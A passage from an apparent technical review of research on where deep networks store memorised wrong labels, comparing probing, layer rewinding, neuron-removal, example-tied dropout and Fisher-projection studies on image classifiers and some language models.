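The same geometry can also describe double descent. Stephenson and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-100 with 10% label noise and measured the class manifolds of the test images. In the fully trained networks, manifold dimension fell, rose and fell again as width increased, and test accuracy dipped at the widths where the dimension was high. Radius and centre correlation changed in only one direction as width increased.

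Near the interpolation threshold, each class spreads in more directions along the boundaries, which makes the classes harder to separate. Stephenson and colleagues suggest that a wider layer allows a class to spread in more directions but also leaves more room to keep the classes apart without crowding them against the boundaries. They do not establish the mechanism, and the link to test accuracy is a correlation.

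### Prediction depth

Capacity describes whole classes. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, developed a measure for single images, the prediction depth. It uses nearest-neighbour probes:

1. Run the training images through the trained network and store their representations at the input, after each main layer or block, and at the output.
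2. At each of these points, find the 30 training images whose representations lie nearest to that of the image in question, and take the most common training label among them.
3. Find the earliest point from which this vote agrees with the network's final answer and continues to agree all the way to the output. That is the prediction depth.

Suppose the network's answer is "cat" and the votes are "ship" at the input, "cat" after layer 1, "dog" after layer 2 and "cat" from layer 3 onwards. The prediction depth is 3. The agreement after layer 1 doesn't count, because the vote changes to "dog" after layer 2.

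Baldock and colleagues measured prediction depth in ResNet-18, VGG-16 and fully connected networks on four data sets, using 250 networks for each combination of architecture and data set. Average prediction depth was lowest for Fashion-MNIST, a set of simple clothing pictures, followed by photographs of house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It was also higher for individual images that look confusing or mislabelled. When a network reached its final answer for an image in its early layers, that answer was more likely to be correct and to match other networks' answers, and the network had usually learnt the image earlier in training.

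When a mislabelled image is held out of training, the network often classifies it in the early layers as whatever it appears to show. When the image is in the training set, the network has to connect it with the wrong label, and it usually does so only in the last layers. Comparing these two depths separates images that look like another class from those that are hard to classify either way.

Baldock and colleagues also trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 after randomising 40% of the labels. In the early layers, the nearest neighbours of a mislabelled image mostly had the label of its original class. In deeper layers, fewer neighbours had that label and most had the random one. This agrees with the finding of Stephenson and colleagues, but the nearest-neighbour method, unlike theirs, does not depend on flat boundaries between classes. The order across layers also resembled the order in training, where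 networks learn true classes before random labels.

But late decisions can occur without any label noise. In another experiment, Baldock and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell horses from deer with correct labels. They replaced the usual cross-entropy with a loss that stops driving weight changes once an answer is right, however narrowly. They also used very small training steps, each calculated from the whole training set. The network grouped its training images accurately only in the very last layers. Its top two scores differed by about 0.0002 on average, compared with 16 after ordinary training. The depth at which a label becomes visible therefore depends on the training method as well as on whether the network had to memorise the label.

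Deeper layers can also turn a correct prediction on a new image into a wrong one. Baldock and colleagues picked 100 CIFAR-10 images that were difficult when held out but easy when in the training set. ResNet-18 was right 25% of the time on these held-out images, while the nearest-neighbour vote at its fourth probe was right 98% of the time. Finding such images requires their labels, so a developer couldn't simply get the same gain on unlabelled data.

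### Reading true classes from a memorising network

If the true class is still visible in a network that has memorised wrong labels, a suitable probe should classify new images better than the network itself. Simran Ketha and Venkatakrishnan Ramaswamy tested this in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025, revised 2026). Their probe, the minimum-angle subspace classifier, works on one layer at a time. For each class, it takes the layer's representations of all training images with that label, including the wrongly labelled ones, and finds enough of the main directions in which they lie to account for 99% of the variance. It then assigns a new image to the class whose set of directions is at the smallest angle to the image's representation.

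In an invented layer with three units, the directions for "cat" span the plane of units 1 and 2, and those for "dog" span the plane of units 2 and 3. A new image has activations (3, 4, 1). Its nearest point in the cat plane is (3, 4, 0), at an angle of about 11 degrees, and its nearest point in the dog plane is (0, 4, 1), at about 36 degrees. The probe classifies the image as "cat" because the angle to the cat plane is smaller.

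Ketha and Ramaswamy trained several kinds of network on noisy labels until each network fitted nearly all of its labels or had run for 500 epochs. The table gives the test accuracy of the probe on the best layer as a percentage gain over the network's own test accuracy, so a gain of 100% means twice the accuracy.

| Network and data | 20% random labels | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | +11% | +32% | +75% | +160% |
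| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | +7% | +34% | +85% | +189% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | +2% | +6% | +27% | +60% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | +34% | +53% | +65% | +45% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | −0.4% | +20% | +67% | +119% |

When 80% of the MNIST labels were randomised, about 72% were wrong. The fully connected network classified only 34% of new digits correctly, but probes on its later layers classified over 80% correctly. With 40% random labels, a probe on one hidden layer also gave the true label for over 90% of the training images, although about 36% of the labels it was given were wrong.

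Averaging explains part of this. If 72% of labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over ten classes, 28% of the images labelled "cat" are cats and about 8% come from each of the other nine classes. If a layer groups images of cats together, the probe can pick them out as the largest group with that label. Other simple probes, including nearest neighbours and the average representation of each class, had broadly similar accuracy.

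In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026), Ketha and Ramaswamy report that the probe tended to work best on layers with many units, whether those layers were early or deep. In ResNet-18, these were the earliest layers, with 16,384 activations each. With a lot of label noise, the probe was more accurate on some of these layers before any training than the network was at its best epoch. In such a case the probe is mostly using information that was already in the pictures, so its accuracy is weak evidence of what the layer learnt.

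In most of the other networks, probe accuracy rose with the network's accuracy early in training. The network's accuracy then fell steeply as it memorised the random labels, while the accuracy of probes on the best layers fell less and levelled off. Training had improved these representations, and memorisation undid only part of the improvement.

The probe also found true classes after training on entirely random labels, when Ketha and Ramaswamy then gave it the true training labels. On the last hidden layer of an MNIST network, it classified 95% of new digits correctly, but a nearest-neighbour classifier does at least as well on raw MNIST pixels. On CIFAR-100, AlexNet's best layer reached only 4%, against 1% for guessing. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) likewise found that probe accuracy dropped significantly in deeper layers when training used entirely random labels and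 no altered copies of the images. True classes are easiest to recover after memorisation when much of the training data still has true labels.

### Using the hidden information to repair a network

Ketha and Ramaswamy used their probe to relabel the noisy training images, then trained the memorising network on the new labels for up to 30 epochs. Test accuracy rose clearly for the fully connected MNIST network and the small convolutional networks, especially with a lot of label noise. It barely improved for AlexNet on CIFAR-100, and it fell for AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet with 20% random labels, because the probe corrected about 6% of the training labels but replaced about 24% with wrong ones. The retrained networks were generally no more accurate on new images than the probe. Ketha and Ramaswamy also needed correctly labelled images to choose the best layer, and they set these aside from the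 test data.

Ketha and Ramaswamy later found a repair that needs no retraining. They showed that the minimum-angle probe adds up squares of activations, which a single ordinary layer can't do, and designed a simpler, linear probe with one direction per class. Copying the probe's directions for the last hidden layer into the network's output weights, and setting the output constants to zero, makes the network give exactly the probe's answers. This significantly raised test accuracy in the later phase of training in most of the networks. ResNet-18 was an exception, and the change lowered its accuracy at low noise levels.

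In these cases the last hidden layer still contained better information about new images than the trained output weights used. But the random labels were not necessarily stored in the output weights. Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer of their networks and concluded that most memorisation happens below it. Both findings can be true if the last hidden layer carries the true class in some directions and memorised details in others. The trained output weights respond to both, while class directions based on many images are mostly unaffected by the details of any one image.

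The choice of probe matters for the same reason. A standard linear probe, trained by gradient descent to fit the noisy labels, generally did worse than the linear probe built from class directions, and on some layers its accuracy fell along with the network's. Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest that this probe does badly because it, like the network, is trained to fit the wrong labels.

### Comparing noisy and clean networks

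Another approach is to compare a network that has memorised wrong labels with one trained on clean data. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers by measuring how similar each layer's representations are for every pair of images, then scoring how well the two sets of similarities agree, from 0 to 1. Wei and colleagues describe a similar comparison, in which the deep layers of separately trained networks were much more alike when the networks generalised than when they memorised. True labels give every network the same groups to form, while a memorising network can arrange its images in many ways.

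Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representations. It connects the early layers of one trained network to the deeper layers of another and trains only a small layer between them, which converts the output of the first into input for the second. If the combined network performs well, the early layers' output contains the information the deeper layers use.

High similarity in early layers is weak evidence that they have learnt the same things. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) connected the early layers of an untrained ResNet-18 to the deeper layers of one trained on CIFAR-10, with little loss of accuracy. The untrained and trained early layers were also similar as measured by CKA. So if the early layers of networks trained on noisy and clean labels match, part of the reason may be that neither network's early layers do much more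 than random weights can.

*Understanding Memorization using Representation Similarity Analysis and Model Stitching* (2024) applied both tools to networks trained with different amounts of label noise. It confirmed some earlier findings but described the evidence on where memorisation happens as contradictory. Gupta, Saha and Rai (2026), in *Probing Layer-Wise Memorization and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Model Stitching*, extended the comparison to four convolutional designs, including ResNet-50, on three image data sets. When they "cleaned" a noisy network by removing the noise from its early layers, memorisation dropped drastically, generalisation improved, and the deeper layers became more similar to those of the clean network. When they combined noisy early layers with clean deeper ones, the network could not memorise perfectly.

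Gupta and colleagues take the second result as a sign that deeper layers play the dominant role in memorisation. However, the first result shows that deeper layers depend on what earlier layers pass to them. A noisy network needed both its early and its deeper layers to fully reproduce the wrong labels, even though probes would find those labels only near the output.

### Why a label that appears late need not be stored late

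An early layer can store the detail that a memorised label depends on, even if probes find the label only near the output. In a hypothetical network, cats typically lie about 10 units apart in every layer. After training, layer 3 shifts one photograph of a cat, mislabelled "truck", by 0.5 units in an unusual direction, and each later layer doubles any shift in that direction. The photograph is then off by 1 unit in layer 4, 8 units in layer 7 and 16 units in layer 8. Its nearest neighbours are cats up to layer 7, but in layer 8 it lies among the trucks. A probe would first find the memorised label in layer 8, although only the weights of layer 3 contain anything specific to this photograph.

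It is just as possible that early layers learn only general features, which still differ slightly from one cat to the next, and that the weights of layer 8 identify this particular cat by its combination of features. The probes would give the same results in both networks. Finding the true class in early layers doesn't show where the memorised labels are stored either, because a layer can group mislabelled cats with other cats and still give each of them a small, distinctive signal.

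Stephenson and colleagues' own rewinding test hints that early weights matter for fitting the labels. Early representations kept their geometry while the network memorised, but to reach its final training accuracy, the network needed early-layer weights from later in training than its deeper-layer weights. The early layers may have been learning small details that the random labels depended on, or the deeper layers may simply have adapted to the early layers' latest weights and no longer worked with older ones.

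Language models can also use parts of a correct calculation to produce a memorised wrong answer. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examined models that had learnt tasks such as addition from data with some wrong answers. Even when a model gave a wrong answer it had memorised, its earlier layers had computed intermediate results of the correct calculation, and its later layers needed these results to produce the memorised answer.

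## Does changing a layer's weights show that memorisation sits there?

Probes find the layer where a memorised label becomes readable, but the network may store it elsewhere. Changing the weights is a more direct test, because if one layer holds the wrong labels, resetting or editing that layer should make the network forget them. When Stephenson and colleagues rewound a single late layer of VGG-16, most of the lost test accuracy came back, which suggests that memorisation sits in the late layers. Two years later, in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues also changed one layer at a time, and concluded that the layers that contribute to memorisation are generally not the final ones.

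They trained ResNet-9, ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. In most experiments, 10% of the training images had a wrong label and training lasted 50 epochs. Unlike Stephenson and colleagues, they measured the effect of their changes separately on clean (correctly labelled) and mislabelled training images.

### Gradient accounting

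The gradient of the loss, which determines each training step, is a sum over training images, so it splits into a part from the clean images and a part from the mislabelled ones. Maini and colleagues measured the length of both parts in every layer, a method they call gradient accounting. If the last layers did most of the memorising, the mislabelled images should dominate the gradient there.

Maini and colleagues found no such layer. In ResNet-9, the parts from clean and mislabelled images were about equally long throughout the network, although there were nine times as many clean images. Even with 1% label noise, the part from the mislabelled images was only slightly shorter. They suggest that clean images of the same class pull the weights in a common direction, whereas the network has to fit each mislabelled image separately. The two parts also pointed in nearly opposite directions. Their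 cosine similarity, which is −1 for exact opposites, stayed below −0.75 in every layer for most of epochs 10 to 30, when the network was learning the wrong labels.

This is weak evidence about location, because the balance between the two parts follows from simple geometry:

difference between the lengths of the two parts ≤ length of the combined gradient

Maini and colleagues observed that the combined gradient was much smaller than the gradient from either the clean or the mislabelled images alone. The two gradients must then be almost equal and opposite in any layer, whether it stores the wrong labels or only passes them on. For example, if the clean images contribute +1.0 to the gradient of some weight and the total is +0.1, the mislabelled images must contribute −0.9. Stephenson and colleagues also found that the two groups contributed similarly late in training, but they reached the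 opposite conclusion about where memorisation sits.

Gradients also did poorly in a direct test. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, forced 12-layer language models to learn wrong labels in two known layers, then checked whether several methods could find those layers. A gradient-based method's top choice was correct only a little over 60% of the time, while retraining single layers was almost always correct.

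### Rewinding, scored on the wrong labels

Until epoch 30, the networks in Maini and colleagues' rewinding experiments gave fewer than 20% of the mislabelled images their wrong labels. Yet resetting a single layer of the finished network to its weights from before epoch 30 did not reduce accuracy on those labels. So the network could still produce the wrong labels when one layer's weights came from before it had memorised most of them.

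The layers that mattered for the mislabelled images were mostly the same ones that mattered for the clean images. They varied with the network and the data, and even in this study they were sometimes late in the network. In ResNet-50, the third stage was the most critical on CIFAR-10, but the fourth and last stage was more important on MNIST.

Rewinding has two weaknesses as a test of storage. A layer that every image depends on will seem critical for the mislabelled images even if it stores nothing about them. Layers also learn at different speeds, so rewinding a layer that settles early will do little harm, whatever the layer stores. Maini and colleagues designed their next experiment to avoid both problems.

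### Retraining one layer on clean images only

The experiment has four steps:

1. Train a network until it has memorised its wrong labels.
2. Re-initialise one layer and freeze all the others.
3. Train that layer for up to 20 epochs on the clean images only.
4. Check how often the network gives the mislabelled images their wrong labels.

For most layers of ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, including the last few, the network again predicted almost all of the wrong labels, even though the new layer had never trained on these images. Guessing would match about 10% of the wrong labels, and a network that had learnt only from clean images would match even fewer, because it would usually give the true class. The frozen layers must therefore still hold the information that ties each image to its wrong label. The reset layer is redundant for memorisation, in the sense that the network can produce the wrong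 labels without anything that layer had learnt from them.

If the wrong labels do not come back, however, the result does not show whether the retrained layer stored them. Suppose again that layer 3 gives one mislabelled cat a small, distinctive signal, which layer 5 has to pass on. None of the clean images produces this signal, so retraining layer 5 on them does not determine what the layer does with it. Weights that pass the signal on can fit the clean images just as well as weights that cancel it. If retraining produces weights that cancel it, the wrong label disappears even though layer 5 never stored it.

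In a similar case on MNIST, accuracy on the wrong labels rose above 70% while Maini and colleagues retrained layer 5 of ResNet-9, then ended below 10%. The frozen layers did not change, so they still contained enough information to reproduce most of the wrong labels after the network had stopped giving them. Someone who saw only the final accuracy would have concluded that the memorisation was in layer 5. Maini and colleagues state this one-way rule clearly but do not always follow it. In an appendix, they call layers 4 and 5 important for memorising wrong labels, apparently because retraining did not bring those labels back.

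A successful result is also limited evidence, because the reset layer may have held a second copy of what the frozen layers contain. A more serious problem is that Maini and colleagues retrained one layer at a time, and two layers can each be redundant only while the other is intact. The results therefore rule out that the last layer alone holds the wrong labels, but not that the last three layers hold them together, which is closer to what Stephenson and colleagues and Wang and Yang propose. Testing that would require resetting all three at once and retraining them on clean images.

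Maini and colleagues repeated the experiment with unusual but correctly labelled images in place of mislabelled ones. When they retrained each layer on typical images only, accuracy on the unusual ones still reached 100% for every layer. This is less surprising than the return of wrong labels, because typical images of a class help predict the true labels of unusual ones.

### How many neurons does a wrong label depend on?

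If no single layer is responsible for memorisation, a few neurons scattered over many layers might be. To find them, Maini and colleagues searched for the neurons whose removal would change the network's answer for one image. In convolutional layers, they treated each channel as a neuron. A channel is the set of activations that detect one pattern across the image.

At each step, the search used gradients to pick the neuron that mattered most for the chosen image and least for a random batch of others, then set that neuron's activation to zero. It repeated this until the network's answer for the chosen image changed. The search also averaged the network's answers over five versions of the image with random noise added. Without this, it might have relied on the tiny changes that can fool almost any image classifier.

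The test covered 1,000 clean and 1,000 mislabelled CIFAR-10 images in ResNet-9, with results averaged over 30 training runs. Changing the network's prediction required removing an average of 5.1 neurons for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a clean one. For more than 90% of the mislabelled images, removing fewer than ten neurons was enough. Removing these neurons also reduced accuracy on the other training images less than removing those for clean images did. The neurons were scattered over several layers, with a similar distribution for clean and mislabelled images.

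The count helps find labelling errors. Ranking images by how few removals they need places a randomly chosen mislabelled image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one 89% of the time. Two older methods, which rank images by how late a network learns them and by how soon it forgets them, reached 87% and 93% respectively.

It is less clear that five neurons "contain" a memorised label. The search stops as soon as the answer changes, so it finds a small set of neurons needed to produce the label, not everything that helps produce it. If a signal passes through ten channels in sequence, removing any one of them blocks the signal. Clean images may need more removals because the network has learned several independent ways to reach the same answer from many similar training images.

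A different kind of memorisation also appears to sit outside the last layers. Networks often rely on spurious correlations, such as an object's usual background, and then have to memorise the minority of training images that break the pattern. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports experiments that disturbed or switched off selected neurons. The neurons critical for minority images were spread across several early layers rather than the final few.

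### Example-tied dropout

Maini and colleagues then tried to decide in advance where memorisation would go. Their example-tied dropout divides each layer's neurons into two groups, whereas ordinary dropout switches off neurons at random. A fixed share are generalisation neurons, which are always active. The rest are memorisation neurons. Each training image has its own small set of these, which are active only when the network trains on that image. All the memorisation neurons are switched off at test time.

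Every image trains the generalisation neurons, so features that many images share can build up there. A detail of one image is easier to store in that image's own neurons, where training on other images interferes less. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-9 with 10% label noise before and after switching off the memorisation neurons. "Mislabelled" is how often the network gave the wrong label it had trained on.

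| Data | Clean training images, before → after | Mislabelled training images, before → after | Test images, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% → 90.8% | 99.3% → 3.1% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 99.2% | 100% → 0.1% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.9% → 95.8% | 99.6% → 1.4% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

On CIFAR-10 the network forgot nearly all the wrong labels it had memorised. It gave the assigned wrong label for 3.1% of the mislabelled images, not far above the roughly 1.9% expected by accident. That estimate assumes that the network makes mistakes on the mislabelled images as often as on new ones (17.3%, given its test accuracy of 82.7%), and that the mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes.

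The loss of nine percentage points in accuracy on clean training images is partly a sign that the method works. Most of the clean images that the network now got wrong were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled in the original data set, so it had probably memorised them as well. Giving the network more generalisation neurons reduced this loss but increased memorisation. When Maini and colleagues raised the share of generalisation neurons from 10% to 60%, with 20% of neurons for each image's memorisation set, clean accuracy rose from 86.9% to 95.0% and accuracy on the wrong labels rose from 2.8% to 6.9%. A network trained with ordinary dropout and one with most of its weights removed both still fitted more than 99% of the wrong labels.

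*FairDropout* (2025) applies the method to the minority images that break a spurious correlation. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) adapts it to language models with up to 1.7 billion weights by giving each repeated text its own neurons. Removing those neurons closed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen texts, and the model still predicted new text at least as well as a normally trained one.

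Ghosal and colleagues tried a stricter separation, in which repeated texts trained only the memorisation neurons and all other texts trained only the general neurons. The model became clearly worse because its general neurons no longer learnt from the repeated texts. Removing the memorisation neurons damaged it further, because the general neurons had come to rely on them even though the two groups had trained on different texts. Damage after removing part of a network is therefore poor evidence that the part held general knowledge.

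Example-tied dropout shows that a network can keep memorised labels in chosen neurons if its training encourages this. Every layer of ResNet-9 had its own memorisation neurons, so the experiment does not show which layers an ordinary network would use for memorisation.

### Fisher projection

Resetting a layer removes everything it has learnt. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) removed only part of what a layer had learnt, using a method that Merullo and colleagues developed in 2025 to edit language models.

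The Fisher information for a single layer is a matrix. Each of its eigenvectors is a direction, meaning a particular combination of changes to the layer's weights. The eigenvalue λ measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to a change in that direction, averaged over a set of images. Moving the weights a small distance *d* in that direction changes the predictions by about ½λ*d*², measured as a KL divergence.

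Fisher projection splits a layer's trained weights into components along these directions, keeps the *k* components with the largest eigenvalues and sets the rest to zero. The other layers' weights stay the same, but Bernstein and colleagues recalculated the batch normalisation statistics each time. If accuracy on ordinary images recovers at a smaller *k* than accuracy on memorised images, the layer stores the two at least partly separately.

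Directions with small eigenvalues may hold memorised content, because a large effect on a single image can be small when averaged over all images. Suppose a component of length 0.5 lies in a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.001. Removing it changes the average prediction by only about 0.0001. But if that direction affects just one of 50,500 training images, the eigenvalue for that image alone is 50.5, and its prediction changes by about 6.3. The formula is only a rough guide for a change this large, but the network could easily lose a memorised label this way.

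Bernstein and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on two altered versions of CIFAR-10. They added 500 images of random noise, each with a random label, to one version and gave 10% of the photographs in the other a wrong label. Both networks fitted all their training data.

| What the network had to memorise | Layer edited | Images used for the Fisher information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 noise images | First | All training images | About 45 directions give almost full accuracy on photographs but under 30% on noise images |
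| 500 noise images | Last | All training images | All accuracies rise together; no separation |
| 10% wrong labels | First | Clean only, or a sample of all | Partial separation with either set |
| 10% wrong labels | Second-last convolution | Clean only | Separation; some true labels return |
| 10% wrong labels | Second-last convolution | A sample of all | Weaker separation |
| 10% wrong labels | All layers together | Clean only | Separation |
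| 10% wrong labels | All layers together | A sample of all | Separation breaks down |

The first convolution of a standard ResNet-20 has 432 weights, so 45 directions are about a tenth of them. The other directions mattered little for photographs but were necessary for most of the noise images. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that early layers hold only what generalises. However, the first layer works directly on the pixels, and pure noise looks nothing like a photograph, so the layer may be able to separate noise images from photographs even though it could not separate a mislabelled cat from other cats.

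Two further measurements support this caution. Bernstein and colleagues calculated how much each group of images contributed to each direction in the first layer. As expected, photographs dominated the directions with the largest eigenvalues, and noise images dominated those with the smallest. But the ratio between the contributions of mislabelled and clean photographs was constant across the whole range. The researchers also removed the nine directions to which the prediction for one noise image was most sensitive. Accuracy on the whole set of noise images fell from 100% to 75.6%, while accuracy on training photographs stayed at 100%, so the network did not store each noise image separately. The same edit for one mislabelled photograph left the network reproducing the wrong labels of all mislabelled photographs with 99.8% accuracy.

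The results for wrong labels also depended on which images were included in the calculation. The formula uses the network's own output probabilities rather than the training labels, so adding mislabelled images changes the result only because the network responds to them differently. Including mislabelled images makes some of the directions they depend on look important, so the projection keeps those directions. The best separation therefore requires knowing which labels are wrong, and a developer who knew that could also correct the labels and train again.

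As with retraining, failure to separate memorised from general information in the last layer does not show that the layer stores nothing memorised. The two may overlap there, or the layer may read out both in the same way. Nearly everything the last layer needed for its predictions lay in about 5% of its directions, which leaves little to separate.

### A small transformer that memorises tasks

Bernstein and colleagues also trained a three-block transformer on numerical data rather than images. Each input was a series of 20 pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a list of five numbers and *y* = *w* · *x*. The hidden list *w*, which defines the task, stays the same within a series. To predict the last *y*, the model has to work out *w* from the earlier pairs. The model was trained on a limited set of tasks. It first learnt a method that also worked for new tasks, then got worse at new tasks as it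 memorised the training tasks.

Projection reversed part of this decline only in the fully connected part of the second block. Keeping only the top directions there made the model worse on its training tasks but better on new ones, closing about half of the gap to its best earlier performance. In the attention layers, and in the first and third blocks, projection only made the model worse. So the removable memorisation in this model was in the middle block. But memorising a task that recurs in many training series differs from memorising a single wrong label, and a network with three blocks has few places to store what it memorises.

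Bernstein and colleagues warn that the pattern across layers may change qualitatively in larger models. They also treated each layer separately, so their method misses anything that depends on weights in several layers at once.

### Why the studies disagree

Stephenson and colleagues and Wang and Yang found that undoing late layers improved results on new data. Maini and colleagues found that undoing late layers left the wrong labels in place. The experiments differ in many ways:

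| | Stephenson and colleagues | Wang and Yang | Maini and colleagues | Bernstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | VGG-16, AlexNet, ResNet-18 | Five fully connected layers | ResNet-9, ResNet-50, vision transformer | ResNet-20 |
| Data | CIFAR-100 | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, MNIST, SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
| Label noise | 50% in the main experiment | A range of levels | Mostly 10%, also 5% and 20% | 10%, or 500 noise images |
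| Training | Up to 1,000 epochs | 10,000 epochs | 50 epochs | 200 epochs |
| Regularisation | No weight decay; dropout in VGG-16 | None reported | None reported | Weight decay |
| Change to the weights | Rewinding one layer | Re-initialising one layer | Rewinding or retraining one layer | Removing part of one or all layers |
| Main score | Test accuracy | Test loss and recovered-label loss | Accuracy on wrong labels | Test accuracy and accuracy on wrong and true labels |

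**The score** is the most likely explanation, because it would make the findings compatible. Test accuracy is a poor measure of forgetting when there is little label noise. In the dropout experiment on SVHN, accuracy on the wrong labels fell by 98 percentage points, while test accuracy rose by 0.1. Test accuracy may also recover without any forgetting, if a rewound late layer responds less to the accidental details that mislead the network on new images but still passes on the much stronger signal from a memorised image.

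Stephenson and colleagues did plot training accuracy after each rewind, but they combined clean and mislabelled images. Maini and colleagues report no test accuracy for their rewound networks. The dropout and Fisher projection experiments measured both, but neither method undoes the training of a whole layer, so their results do not establish what rewinding does.

**The amount of label noise** could also matter. The main experiment of Stephenson and colleagues used 100 classes and randomised half the labels, which adds about 4.3 bits of label noise per image. Ten classes with 10% wrong labels add only about 0.8 bits. Both data sets have 50,000 training images, so Nikolaou's proof implies that the first network had to store more than five times as much noise. Wang and Yang found that deeper layers contributed more to fitting the training data as noise increased, so late layers may become important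 only when there is a lot to memorise.

Each team used only its own methods. Stephenson and colleagues saw the late change in geometry over a wide range of noise levels. Maini and colleagues got similar gradient results from 1% to 99% noise, but rewound and retrained layers only at 5%, 10% and 20%. Neither study rewound layers at both low and high noise and measured how well the network then fit the wrong labels.

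Architecture clearly affects which layers are critical, as suggested by the differences between ResNet-50's results on two data sets and among the three networks of Maini and colleagues. But skip connections alone can't explain the conflict, because rewinding late layers also helped ResNet-18, which has them. Architecture did matter when Ketha and Ramaswamy replaced output weights, with ResNet-18 as the exception. They point out that none of their probes found better information about new images in ResNet-18's later layers than the network already used. The two main studies have no network in common.

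**Regularisation** is the least tested of the four. Stephenson and colleagues say they used none, but their description of VGG-16 lists dropout in two of its fully connected layers. Dropout can limit memorisation, so it might have shifted some from those layers to the convolutional layer before them. It can't fully explain the late effect, which also appeared in AlexNet and ResNet-18, where they list no dropout. The four studies also differ in training length and step size, and none varied regularisation alone.

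The conflict may also owe something to the assumption that memorisation must sit either in the last layers or elsewhere. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, studied networks that learn to represent images without any labels. Such a network learns to give two altered copies of a photograph similar representations. For each layer, they compared the distance between the copies in a network trained on that photograph with the distance in a network trained without it:

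memorisation = (distance without − distance with) / (distance without + distance with)

In a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, the average score rose steadily from 0.09 after the first layer to 0.31 after the eighth. Each convolution after the first added about the same amount, between 0.027 and 0.034, so the higher totals at deeper layers don't show that those layers memorise more. In a small vision transformer, by contrast, the fully connected layers of deeper blocks did add more, with 0.022 in block 12 compared with 0.011 in block 2.

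If classifiers trained on wrong labels behave like that ResNet-9, probes would detect memorisation near the output, but resetting any single layer would remove little of it. That would fit most of the evidence on both sides, except for the strong recovery when Stephenson and colleagues rewound one late layer. Explaining that recovery would require rewinding each layer of the same network, trained with 10% and with 50% label noise, and each time measuring the network's accuracy on new images and checking whether it gives mislabelled training images their wrong or true labels.

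## Why would training treat early and deeper layers differently?

If researchers knew how training changes each layer, they could predict where a network should store wrong labels and test the prediction. They have proposed several mechanisms. Most explain why memorising differs from learning a pattern, but few explain why memorising should happen at a particular depth.

### Random labels cancel early in training

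Stephenson and colleagues looked for an explanation in the gradient. A classifier computes a score for each class, takes the exponential of each score and divides it by *Z*, the sum of all the exponentials, to get a probability. The cross-entropy loss on one image is therefore

loss = log *Z* − score of the training label

Only the second term depends on the label, so the gradient also splits into a label-dependent and a label-independent part. Take a weight in the final layer that connects one unit to the score for "cat". Let φ(*x*) be the unit's activation on image *x*, and φ̄ its average over all training images. The two parts are

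label-dependent part = −average of *t*(*x*) × (φ(*x*) − φ̄)

label-independent part = +average of *p*(*x*) × (φ(*x*) − φ̄)

Here *t*(*x*) is 1 if the training label is "cat" and 0 otherwise, and *p*(*x*) is the probability that the network assigns to "cat". At the start of training, *p*(*x*) is nearly the same for every image, so the label-independent part almost vanishes because the differences from the average add up to zero. The label-dependent part is large only if images with the same label tend to activate the unit in the same way.

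Suppose half the training images are cats and half are dogs, and the unit's activation is 3 on every cat and 1 on every dog. The average is 2, so cats differ from it by +1 and dogs by −1. With true labels, half the images are labelled "cat" and each contributes +1, so the label-dependent part of the gradient is −0.5 and gradient descent increases the weight. With random labels, about half of the images labelled "cat" are dogs, whose −1s cancel the +1s of the real cats.

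The cancellation is rarely exact. With 10,000 images, chance typically leaves a remainder of about 0.005, a hundredth of the gradient from true labels. But in a layer of 10,000 units with unrelated activations, the remainders would together form a gradient about as large as the one from the single shared feature. A network with enough units can therefore memorise random labels by combining many weak chance correlations between activations and labels.

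Measurements on a VGG-16 network trained with half of the labels permuted agreed with this account. Early in training, the part of the gradient that depends on the labels was much larger for correctly labelled images than for images with permuted labels. This helps explain why the network at first gave many mislabelled images their true labels.

The argument is more useful for explaining when memorisation starts than which layers it ends up in. The formula for earlier layers has the same form, with an extra factor for the effect of the layers that follow, so random labels should cancel at every depth. Stephenson and colleagues also ruled out the explanation that vanishing gradients left the early layers with too weak a signal to memorise anything. The gradients in those layers became small only well after the network had memorised its labels.

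Perhaps the early layers finish learning before the random labels begin to matter. That is consistent with their representations settling early, but not with their weights taking longer to settle than those of the deeper layers. Stephenson and colleagues say they could not explain the abrupt change near the output.

### Small weight changes in wide networks

The cancellation argument holds only while a network's weights are close to their starting values. In very wide networks, the weights stay close to those values throughout training, so Stephenson and colleagues suggest that wider networks may rely more on shared features.

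A wide network can change its output a lot while each weight changes very little, because so many weights contribute. Suppose the final layer has to raise one score by 1, and each of the *H* units feeding into it has an activation of about 1 in size. If all *H* weights move in the helpful direction, each needs to change by only 1/*H*. With starting weights of typical size 1/√*H*, the changes are:

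| Width | Typical starting weight | Change in each weight | Relative change | Distance from initialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1% | 0.01 |

The distance the weights move falls in proportion to 1/√*H*, even though the wide layer has more weights. A similar calculation for a square hidden layer gives the same trend. This agrees with Wang and Yang's finding that layers moved less in networks beyond the diagonal.

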